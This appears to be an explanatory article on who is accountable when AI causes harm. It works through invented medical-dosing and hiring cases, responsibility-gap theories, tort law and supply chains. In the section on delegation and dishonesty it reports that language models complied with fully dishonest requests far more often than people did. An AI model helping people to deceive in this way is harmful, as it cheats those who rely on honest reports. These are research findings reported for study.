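# Who is responsible when AI causes harm: opacity, negligence and the pressure to release first

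## What does it take to hold someone accountable for harm done by AI?

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer when an AI system injures a person, damages property or causes a financial loss. An AI system has no legal personality, meaning the law does not treat it as a person with rights and duties of its own. Nobody can sue or prosecute it, so a human being or company has to answer in its place. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales for reform, describes in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) the worry that for some harms no person or company will be liable. It calls these cases "liability gaps", and adds that a gap need not be a fault in the law, since many ordinary harms leave nobody liable either.

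An invented case illustrates the difficulties. A hospital uses an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and proposes drug doses. A man arrives with a serious infection and failing kidneys. His doctor is considering gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys, so the man needs smaller or less frequent doses. The assistant recommends the ordinary dose. The doctor, late in a busy shift, approves it, the drug builds up in the man's blood, and he loses much of his hearing. The doctor says that the assistant had been right hundreds of times before. The hospital bought the assistant from a software company and followed the instructions. The company had built it by adjusting another firm's general-purpose model with prescribing records from a data supplier. Few of those records came from patients with kidney disease, but no one can tell whether that is why the assistant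 recommended the ordinary dose.

### Answering to someone

Suppose the man wants one of these people or companies to answer for his injury. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Mark Bovens about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an inspector, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had public officials in mind, but the definition fits a software company just as well.

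Bovens's definition is deliberately narrow. He complains that "accountability" had become a word for good conduct in general, and under his stricter usage openness is not enough. If the software company posts its test results on its website, the injured man can read them, but nobody can make the company explain why the tests included so few patients with kidney disease. The company is accountable if a regulator can summon it, ask that question and order the product off the wards, even if the regulator never gives the order. For Bovens, being held to account differs from volunteering information because it carries the possibility of a consequence, which may be as informal as ruinous publicity.

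By this test, the doctor is the most accountable person in the story. In Bovens's example of medical errors, a disciplinary tribunal calls in the individual physician and tries to establish how far their own performance met professional standards. The engineers who trained the model generally don't face such a tribunal.

An AI assistant can produce an explanation on request, but this does not make it answerable for harm. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) experiments with treating a model as a "proxy actor" and its stated reasons as its account. When the researchers trained three models further on examples of people breaking social norms, the models' stated reasons shifted from complying with safety rules towards self-interest. Such reasons can therefore be evidence about the people who chose the training data. The paper presents the proxy actor as a tool for auditors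 and does not claim that the model is a legal person or deserves blame. It also acknowledges a debate over whether a model's stated reasons match the process that produced its answer.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to pay

Someone who is accountable for harm must explain it, but may or may not have done anything wrong. Everyday talk of "responsibility" confuses several further questions. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

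Causal responsibility means only having been a cause of the outcome, and an outcome can have many causes. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The doctor's approval meets this test, and the hospital's decision to buy the assistant very probably does too. The man's failing kidneys also meet it, though no one would blame them for the outcome.

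Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from causation with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If that person had no reason to expect an explosion, we may doubt that they are to blame even though they caused it.

Legal liability is a duty to pay for a harm or suffer a penalty for it. Someone can be liable even if nobody blames them morally, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness. Porter and colleagues add role responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position. The doctor's role included checking the prescription, and the hospital's included keeping the wards supplied with safe equipment. Failing in a role is often the first step towards blame or liability, but other conditions must also be met.

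### How the assistant came to give that dose

Blame is hard to place in this case because of how such a system is made. In a conventional dosing program, a programmer would have written a rule to reduce the dose if kidney function fell below a certain level. An investigator could read the code and see that the rule was wrong or missing.

Machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, involves no such line. To make a language model, the developer starts with a mathematical formula containing billions of adjustable numbers. A training program gives the formula a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next error smaller. It then repeats this on more text. The Law Commission notes that a person reading a leading model's training data day and night would need thousands of years to finish. The model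 is the formula with the numbers that training produces. The software company in the hospital case then fine-tuned the model for one job by training it further on a smaller set of examples, the prescribing records. Nobody at either company wrote an instruction about gentamicin. The companies chose the examples and the measure of error, which led to behaviour they could test afterwards but could not predict from those choices in advance.

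The choices were also split between firms. The Law Commission lists seven steps in a typical supply chain: preparing data, training the model, designing the software around it, fine-tuning, testing, release, and monitoring in use. Some steps may recur, and each may be carried out by a separate firm, possibly in a different country. For most purposes it is enough to distinguish five roles: the data supplier, the model developer, the company that adapts the model, the deployer (the company or public body that puts the system to use) and the user. One large company can fill several of these roles.

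Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, recall that in the early 2020s it was still reasonable to build accountability around the team that developed an application. Now many applications rest on a few large models, whose owners revise them without publishing a schedule. A hospital might test an AI assistant in March and find by June that the underlying model has changed.

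The result is a black box, a system whose outputs people can see but no one can fully explain. Opacity can mean three different things, and each needs a different remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle. In *State v Loomis*, an American case that the Law Commission recounts, a Wisconsin court had sentenced a man partly on the basis of a program's estimate of his risk of reoffending. The program's method was a trade secret. He challenged the sentence and lost, partly because the estimate was not its only basis. Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle. The injured patient, his lawyer and the judge could read the dosing assistant's complete technical file and learn very little from it without an expert, whom the patient may be unable to afford. A third obstacle is inscrutability, which affects the makers too. The Law Commission quotes Anthropic, one of the leading developers, as saying of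 large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

A court can order a company to disclose its files, and legal aid or an insurer can pay for an expert. But if the people who built the assistant do not know why it chose that dose, the man would not learn the reason from the files or the expert.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if and only if they had enough control over it and were suitably aware of what they were doing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). These two conditions go back to Aristotle. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, applies them to AI, assuming that only humans can be responsible agents.

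Machine learning weakens control at both ends of the chain. The companies upstream controlled the training, but no one there approved the dose. The doctor approved it and could have refused, but how much control that gave the doctor depends on how hard it would have been to refuse. The Law Commission describes automation complacency, in which the person watching a system starts to assume that it is infallible as it improves, and watches less closely. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare looking for errors in fluent, professional-sounding AI output to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph, a task for which human attention is badly suited. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that prepares statements on how English law applies to new technology, included the problem of limited control in its working definition of AI. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's account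 of the draft, the definition covers systems with an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the output.

The knowledge condition is harder to pin down, because people disagree about what one has to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John took the button for a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him, unless his ignorance was his own fault, say because he ignored a large warning sign. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance is no excuse. If John knew about the treadmill, some philosophers think he is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed a broken arm might result, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt.

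The software company did not know that its assistant would give this man too much gentamicin, but it surely knew that such assistants sometimes get doses wrong. Its ignorance may excuse it on the stricter view, but not on the looser one. Even on the stricter view, its excuse is weak if it could easily have tested the assistant on patients with kidney disease and didn't, since that looks much like ignoring the sign on the wall.

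Control and knowledge are spread unevenly along the chain:

| Link | What it controlled | What it knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which patients' records went into the set | That few of them had kidney disease |
| Model developer | The original training, and who got access to the model | That customers might put the model to medical use |
| Adapting company | The fine-tuning, the tests and the warnings to users | How often the assistant erred with such patients |
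| Deployer (the hospital) | Which wards used the assistant, and with what checks | Earlier mistakes that its own staff had caught |
| User (the doctor) | The final prescription | This man's kidney results |

Only the doctor both controlled this prescription and could check the patient's results, so the doctor tends to get the blame. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs all the liability because he or she was closest to the harm and is often the easiest to sue. They consider this unfair when it follows a long series of design and purchasing decisions by other people. Some philosophers go further and argue that there can be a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems right to hold someone responsible even though no one meets the two conditions.

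### The legal categories

Courts have to decide cases whether or not philosophers agree, and they use their own categories. English law's categories closely resemble those in other common-law countries, such as the United States and Australia.

To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. The hospital very likely owed its patient a duty. The Law Commission considers it unclear whether the model developer owed one to a patient it did not know about. Breach depends on what a reasonable hospital or company would have done, and causation on whether the patient would have kept his hearing if the defendant had done it, which is hard to show when no one can explain the model. The harm must also have been foreseeable, meaning a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have expected harm of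 that kind.

Harm can be legally foreseeable even if no one could foresee exactly how it would happen. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passes every safety test and then injures an infant for reasons no one can discover. The injury is still foreseeable, because a machine that moves around small children might hurt one. The maker may nevertheless escape liability if it took all reasonable precautions, since it would then have breached no duty.

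In its final statement, published in July 2026, the Taskforce found no conceptual reason why negligence could not apply to harm from AI, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the statement also discusses non-delegable duties, which a body keeps even when it hands the work to somebody else, and gives an NHS Trust as an example. A hospital under such a duty could not avoid responsibility just by blaming its supplier.

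Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product. It has roots in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 Scottish negligence case in which the judges held that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to a consumer it had never dealt with. From the 1980s European countries, including the UK, went further and made producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The Law Commission notes that one purpose was to place responsibility on the firms in the supply chain best able to reduce the harm and to insure against it. The injured man would have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect harmed him. He would also have to establish that the assistant counts as a product, which is not certain everywhere for software on its own.

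Strict liability is any liability that does not depend on showing that someone was careless. Modern product liability is one form of it. A hospital's liability for its doctor's mistakes, called vicarious liability, is similar. The hospital pays even if it chose and supervised the doctor with perfect care, but someone must still prove that the doctor was at fault.

To convict someone of a crime, the prosecution normally has to prove beyond reasonable doubt both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The law recognises no state of mind in the assistant, and a company generally has one only if a court can attribute to it the state of mind of an individual who acted for it. In the hospital case, nobody meant to harm the patient, and the doctor did not know that the dose was wrong. Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking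 it. If a manager at the software company had read a test report showing repeated errors with kidney patients and released the assistant anyway, a prosecutor could at least examine whether that manager was reckless.

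## Is there a real gap in responsibility?

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that keep learning after they are sold. Matthias argues that the operating manual settles who is responsible for an ordinary machine, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because no one expects a candle to explode. A learning machine, however, can behave in ways that no manual described even if it has no manufacturing flaw.

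His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, in response to its surroundings.
3. Its maker therefore cannot predict or prevent a particular action. If the machine runs on a neural network, as today's language models do, the maker cannot read off what it has learned either.
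4. Often the operator cannot supervise it, because the machine works too fast or has information the operator lacks, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. So there is a growing class of actions over which nobody has enough control.
6. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

One of his examples is a set of office lifts that learn traffic patterns by trial and error. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but learning by trial and error involves mistakes, and the maker could not have foreseen this one. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child.

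The argument applies better to the lifts and the dog than to the hospital's dosing assistant. The assistant learned before the hospital bought it and doesn't change until somebody updates it, so its makers could have tested the same version beforehand.

The third step also depends on what the maker has to predict. The lift company couldn't predict this particular wait, but it could predict that some people would wait a long time. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge in a footnote. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out an error, so he thinks it doesn't help decide who is responsible. Much of the later disagreement depends on whether he was right.

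### Weapons and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers it knows have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers putting the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself on trial, and finds none of these satisfactory. He argues that the more an agent's actions come from its own ends, the less anyone else can be responsible for them.

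Sparrow then argues that respect for an enemy requires that someone be able to take responsibility for the decision to kill them, so it is unethical to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible. He accepts that every war includes some deaths for which nobody can justly be held responsible, but he objects to a weapon that makes such deaths normal.

The argument applies only to very autonomous machines. Sparrow says that weapons which only steer themselves to a target raise no new ethical questions, and he expects even advanced machines to fall somewhere between a tool and a full moral agent. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it sometimes mistakes ambulances for tanks cannot use the machine's "own ends" as an excuse.

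*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) is about punishment. When people are injured, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it, and many philosophers think they are right to. Robots will cause more injuries as they spread, but a robot is unlikely to be a fitting target for this kind of blame. If no human deserves it either, people will want retribution and have nobody to direct it at. Danaher considers this gap much harder to fill than a gap in liability, because an insurer can pay a victim but can't deserve punishment on someone else's behalf.

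This is partly a prediction about psychology, and wanting to punish someone isn't evidence that anyone deserves it. The practical danger is that people will settle for a scapegoat, who in the hospital case would probably be the doctor.

### Four gaps

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there can be gaps in other kinds of responsibility too.

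The gap that Matthias described has been called a culpability gap. For example, an automated car might have an avoidable crash that no individual driver, programmer, supplier or regulator could have predicted or prevented, so each has a legitimate excuse. Such gaps existed before machine learning, since large bureaucracies and companies produce them too. AI adds opacity and makes the excuses easier to find.

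A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for it. This matters even if nobody did anything wrong or was harmed, because the patient has lost an explanation that doctors could previously give.

A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot give citizens the explanations they owe them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American states that used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits. When the systems made mistakes, some contractors could not or would not disclose the reasons. This can happen even when the software does not use machine learning. Power had moved from case workers, whom claimants could question, to programmers and data analysts they never met.

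The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises before any harm occurs. It exists when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. For example, a technology manager might believe that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy or well-being are not her concern. This seems to be a gap in a different sense from the first, because a manager who never considered an obvious danger may well deserve blame. The two are connected because making her duties clear in advance would deprive her of an excuse later.

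Separating the gaps also shows why better explanations of AI would not be enough. Investigators might work out after months of analysis why a system failed, even though no one could have foreseen the failure. And a person who knew how unreliable a system was can be to blame for using it, even if nobody can explain how it works.

### Blame for taking the risk

That last point leads to the most direct reply to Matthias, which is that a company controls the release of an unpredictable system even if it does not control what the system does next. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept a version of this. They think a military commander can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that unlawfully kills civilians, and so can a car company's manager who puts a vehicle with such a system on public roads. They are less sure about engineers, who have less say in these decisions.

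Matthias leaves room for this reply in another footnote, where he says that a maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but that this is "a different point". It is different because the company would then be responsible for the sale, not for the executive's particular wait. Yet people ordinarily hold someone who takes a risk responsible for the resulting harm as well as for taking the risk. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm.

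The reply is less convincing when a system has been released with care. Suppose the software company had tested its assistant thoroughly on patients with kidney disease, found that it made fewer mistakes than doctors, and told the hospital how often it erred. Suppose the hospital had also trained its staff. It would be hard to blame anyone for taking that risk, even though the patient would still have lost his hearing.

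In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes people who deny that responsibility gaps exist from people who accept that they exist but see little reason for concern. Going by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller belong in the second group. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI, provided that its makers had reduced both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as was technically feasible.

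Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have settled standards for bridges, while the standard of care for AI is in dispute. They also worry about letting engineers decide what was feasible. This is a good reason for courts and regulators to set the standard, but it does not show that a responsibility gap would remain once they had set it.

Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices, in which every option violates some serious moral claim. Delegating such a choice to a machine may relieve people of a burden. That could be a reason to let a machine share out scarce ventilators, but it would hardly excuse a wrong dose of gentamicin.

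Other sceptics doubt that AI adds anything special. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that autonomous systems have created a gap. He disagrees both with pessimists, who want to stop using these systems, and with optimists, who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume that it exists. In *Uncovering the gap* (2025), Llorca Albareda argues that the gap is one of two older problems, depending on whether groups can be responsible. If only individuals can be, it is an instance of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding a responsible person when many people each contributed a little. If groups can be too, the question is whether the group involved, perhaps a company, was responsible as a whole.

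Llorca Albareda's reduction suits the dosing case, where several organisations made choices that contributed to the error. It suits Matthias's robot dog less well, because one inventor could build the dog without collaborators or a company and still fail to foresee the gallop. The remaining question would be whether the inventor should have expected an accident of that kind.

### Volunteering to be responsible

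Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, think that a gap in responsibility can remain even when everyone has behaved well, and that people should fill it by volunteering to take responsibility. They describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his is highly confident that it is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement.

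Lang and colleagues reject two possible replies, that he met the standard of care and that he must bear the responsibility as the person in charge. The first reply depends on the assumption that the present standard of care is good enough for opaque systems. They reject the second because he reached the decision together with the machine, and they find it strange to give him all the blame merely because the machine can't take any.

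Lang and colleagues propose that hospitals and their staff take responsibility for explaining AI-assisted decisions to patients and answering for harm afterwards, while developers take responsibility for anticipating errors and preventing them from recurring. For the radiologist, this would include apologising to the family and saying that the failure was his responsibility as the patient's doctor. The hospital might help with the financial losses. Lang and colleagues say that someone who declines to do any of this acts wrongly but is not blameworthy.

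They ask so much because everyone involved chose a system they knew they could not fully understand. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody is to blame. If a developer knowingly accepts a certain rate of unexplained errors, it begins to look responsible in the ordinary way, and it owes an apology rather than offering one freely. If the choice was entirely reasonable, the developer may ask why it owes more than sympathy. The scheme also depends on goodwill, and by Bovens's definition a developer that merely volunteers to correct its errors isn't accountable for them.

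### A theorem about shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that a gap is sometimes unavoidable. They consider groups of people and AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions with little supervision. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a whole to be divided among the members, and propose four axioms for a legitimate division:

1. Attributability: a member gets a share only if its action affected the chance of the outcome.
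2. Foreseeability bound: no member's share is larger than the probability it could have given to that kind of outcome, knowing what it knew and doing what it did.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member has a share above some minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. On a trading floor, for instance, traders and trading agents may respond to each other. Each agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest score among the agents in such loops, and *n* is the number of members in the smallest loop. If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms.

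Some outcomes depend only on the loop, so the first axiom excludes everyone outside it from responsibility for them. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody inside the loop can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, nobody's share of responsibility can exceed that figure, so the shares total at most *n*(1 − Λ). If the loop has three members and Λ is 0.7, each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility. Together they bear at most 90%, so at least 10% belongs to no one, which contradicts the fourth axiom. The proof does not use the third axiom.

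The threshold for a group of three members is about 0.67. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a hospital group scores 0.175 and a trading group 0.621, and the trading group crosses the threshold only when they raise its agents' autonomy further. These figures are illustrative. Their tests on 3,000 simulated groups check that the mathematics is consistent, but not that it describes real organisations. The theorem also requires a feedback loop. The dosing assistant makes a recommendation and the doctor accepts or rejects it, so the theorem does not cover the patient's injury unless the assistant adapts to the doctor's responses.

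A critic would reject the second axiom, and without its upper limit on a person's share of responsibility, the contradiction disappears. In ordinary morality and in the law of negligence, foreseeability is a condition that a person either meets or doesn't, and it doesn't limit their share. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in a thousand chance of killing somebody on the way home, and he kills a pedestrian. Under the axiom, he would bear at most a thousandth of the responsibility, but almost everyone would assign him most of it.

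One could also give up completeness and accept that some of the harm was bad luck. Tibebu and Shemtaga answer that this only moves the threshold if some fixed fraction of the responsibility must still go to someone. They concede that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, which is close to Llorca Albareda's second option.

The limit on foresight also has a problem. In the three-member example, no trader can give a crash a probability above 0.3. But if the loop alone determines whether there is a crash, the same limit applies to "no crash". The two probabilities then add up to at most 0.6, although they have to add up to 1. Even if the traders know very little about the agents' private reasoning, they may still know roughly how often crashes occur, which is the statistical knowledge that Matthias dismissed.

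Counting that knowledge is more reasonable, because people who knowingly take a risk can be responsible for the result without knowing whom it will hurt or how. Some harms will still be nobody's fault, because the risk was worth taking and everyone took proper care, but fewer than Matthias's argument implies.

### What a moral gap means for the law

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion seems to cover both. But there can be legal responsibility without moral responsibility, since under strict liability a victim may receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways society already spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

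If he is right about blame, the law should be slow to find individuals at fault and should look for other ways to compensate victims. Sparrow's argument supports a ban only where it is wrong to act unless someone can be held responsible, as he thinks it is in war. Those who locate responsibility in the decision to release a system would have courts examine what the company knew about the error rate, what it tested and whom it warned. On Llorca Albareda's view, the law must either have good rules for dividing liability among many contributors or be willing to treat the company as the wrongdoer. Tibebu and Shemtaga point to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. The court then doesn't have to work out every defendant's share before the victim is paid.

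Compensation would leave some of the other gaps open. A patient who is compensated may still not know why the doctor prescribed that dose. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may simply pay the compensation, and that liability does not cover risky conduct that has caused no provable harm.

A moral gap matters most in criminal law. If nobody had a guilty mind, a court cannot convict anyone without punishing a person who does not deserve it, which is why Danaher's gap is so hard to fill. A prosecutor who suspected a real wrong would have to look back from the harmful output to the decision to release the system.

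## Why does nobody in the development chain seem to own the harm?

A harmful output can usually be traced to several decisions, made in different companies by people who never met. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article about governments, where many officials contribute to each policy.

Thompson rejected the idea that the person at the top should answer for everything, since a minister may have known nothing about a decision and had no real chance to stop it. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because in practice this excuses each member. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. On this view, officials are not excused because others took part or because somebody else would have done the same thing.

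Judging people individually requires knowing what each of them did. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in 1996 that computers make this harder. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its maker had dropped the mechanical safety locks of earlier models and relied on software. Programmers, engineers, hospital staff and managers all played some part, which illustrates a barrier to accountability known as the problem of "many hands". Nissenbaum described three more barriers. People treat software faults as unavoidable "bugs" and don't ask whether someone was careless. They also blame the computer, which cannot answer for the harm. And software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for what the products do.

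These barriers are not fixed. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, the American regulator restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after the accidents.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning makes all four barriers higher. The habit of blaming bugs is one example. If a model is right 95% of the time, its maker can describe any single mistake as expected error, since no faulty line of code caused it. They see a partial remedy in work on robustness, which requires engineers to define how a model should behave in ordinary, unusual and hostile conditions. If a company has written down that its model should handle patients with kidney disease, a failure with such a patient is much easier to call a fault.

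The person held accountable for a harm need not be the one who caused it. A legal system can designate someone because they have the money to pay, the ability to explain what happened, or a senior position. This avoids the search for a single culprit but risks choosing someone who could have done little about the harm.

### What each company can see

Thompson's officials at least worked for the same government. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines separate organisations linked by flows of data, with particular attention to AI supplied as a service.

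A company that wants AI in its product often uses a model that stays on the developer's computers. The company's software sends text to the model over the internet and gets back an answer. The developer can change the model, restrict its use or withdraw it. The company writes the instructions that accompany each request and decides what to do with the answer. If the model is used to assess job applications, the developer may process millions of requests without learning who got a job, while the company sees every score but none of the training data.

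Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along the chain. (Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem uses the same phrase for something else.) A firm usually knows its own suppliers and customers but knows much less about theirs. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes empirical documentation of these relationships as relatively underdeveloped, so an injured person may not know which companies to ask.

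*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests several reasons why warnings fail to reach the user. Suppliers probably keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons. A supplier may also not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from combining two companies' technology, and may not show until somebody uses the result.

### One rejection, five links

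In an invented example, a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. Her record is good apart from a fourteen-month gap for cancer treatment. She receives a rejection twelve minutes after applying. The employer's screening software scored her 31 out of 100, and the employer had set it to reject anyone below 50.

The recruiter, who is the user, never saw her application. He knew that the software rejected most applicants and could have asked to read some of the rejected applications. He signed nothing with the software company, but under his employer's policy, recruiters make the final decision.

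The employer chose the cut-off and could have lowered it or turned off automatic rejection, but it did not know that the score penalised career gaps. Its contract with the software company made it responsible for using the product lawfully and limited any claim against that company to one year's fees.

The software company had adapted a general-purpose model to score applications. It could have discovered the penalty in an afternoon by submitting pairs of CVs that were identical except for a gap. It never ran the test, because no customer had asked about gaps. Its terms describe the scores as recommendations.

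The model developer knew that some customers used its model in recruitment, but not how this customer turned a score into a rejection. It could have tested the model for such uses or refused to allow them. Its terms forbid employment decisions without human review and leave compliance to customers.

The data supplier had sold the software company the career histories of people who had been promoted, very few of whom had taken a long break. The supplier knew what was in the data and could have added other histories, but it sold the data "as is" without knowing what it was for.

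Each company can offer a fairly reasonable defence of its own choices. A mild penalty for employment gaps might do little damage if a recruiter reads every application, and a strict cut-off might be fair if the scores are sound. Together, the penalty and the cut-off reject a qualified woman because she was ill. The software company has the weakest excuse of the five, since it was best placed to find the problem and the test was inexpensive.

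The contracts remove less responsibility than they seem to. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and the applicant agreed to none of these. A clause between the employer and the software company cannot by itself remove any claim she has against either of them. It can determine which of them pays, and therefore which has a financial reason to look for the problem beforehand. An indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses, can move that cost back to a firm with little control over the model.

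### Delegation and dishonesty

Handing a task to a machine can also make it easier to behave badly on purpose. Nils Köbis and colleagues found this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants in all.

In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. Other participants had a program report for them and instructed it in different ways. Some wrote explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a three, and about three-quarters of them were honest. Some chose the examples the program would learn from. Others just set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them gain from a lie without explicitly telling the program to lie, and only 12% to 16% of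 them were honest. People cheated more with the vaguer methods whether they had to use the program or could choose to.

In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. They did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from people, but the models were far more likely to comply with a fully dishonest request. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

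The stakes were small, and the models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the rates of compliance may not apply to current ones. The die-roll task also doesn't show what a manager with a reputation to lose would do. Still, the experiments cast doubt on ignorance as an excuse, which Thompson would partly have allowed. An employer who asks for "people likely to stay for years" and never asks how the software finds them may have stayed ignorant because it suits him.

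### Can accountability be impossible?

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Nissenbaum, arguing that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable.

The study analysed 15 publications, found by screening 472 search results and following up citations. It also reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project, of whom 13 had a technical background, seven had a legal one and seven worked on AI's social side. The analysis produced 20 themes in nine categories. The spread of responsibility within organisations and its spread between them each appeared in more than 20 passages of the literature and more than 20 of the interviews.

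These conditions reinforce one another. When work passes between companies, documentation gets lost and each company keeps trade secrets, so the whole system becomes harder to understand. Each company can also blame another, which one engineer compared to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure. People who build AI may also have no contact with the professional standards on accountability that are supposed to guide them, a separate theme that came up only in the interviews.

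The claim of impossibility is narrower than the title suggests. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale, and those at the impossible end concern the machine itself, which cannot experience punishment or remorse. A machine does not need to feel remorse if a company can answer for it. The researchers think a company could deal with confusion among its own staff by allocating responsibility clearly and keeping track of it. Most other conditions would need new rules or different incentives. Firms that benefit from present arrangements may resist these changes, which makes accountability politically difficult but far from impossible.

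The evidence also has limits. The interviewers did not set out to ask about these conditions, and one researcher coded all 27 transcripts, although the others reviewed the results. The number of passages on a theme does not measure how common the problem is. Nguyen and colleagues turned their themes into 20 questions and applied them to only one system, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. They found 17 of the 20 conditions, but they describe OpenClaw as the most autonomous agent with public documentation, so the high count is unsurprising.

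### How courts divide the bill

A lawyer might reply that this is not new, because tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, routinely deals with harms that have several causes. If a lorry crashes because its driver was tired, the garage repaired the brakes badly and the council left a hole in the road, a court decides who is liable.

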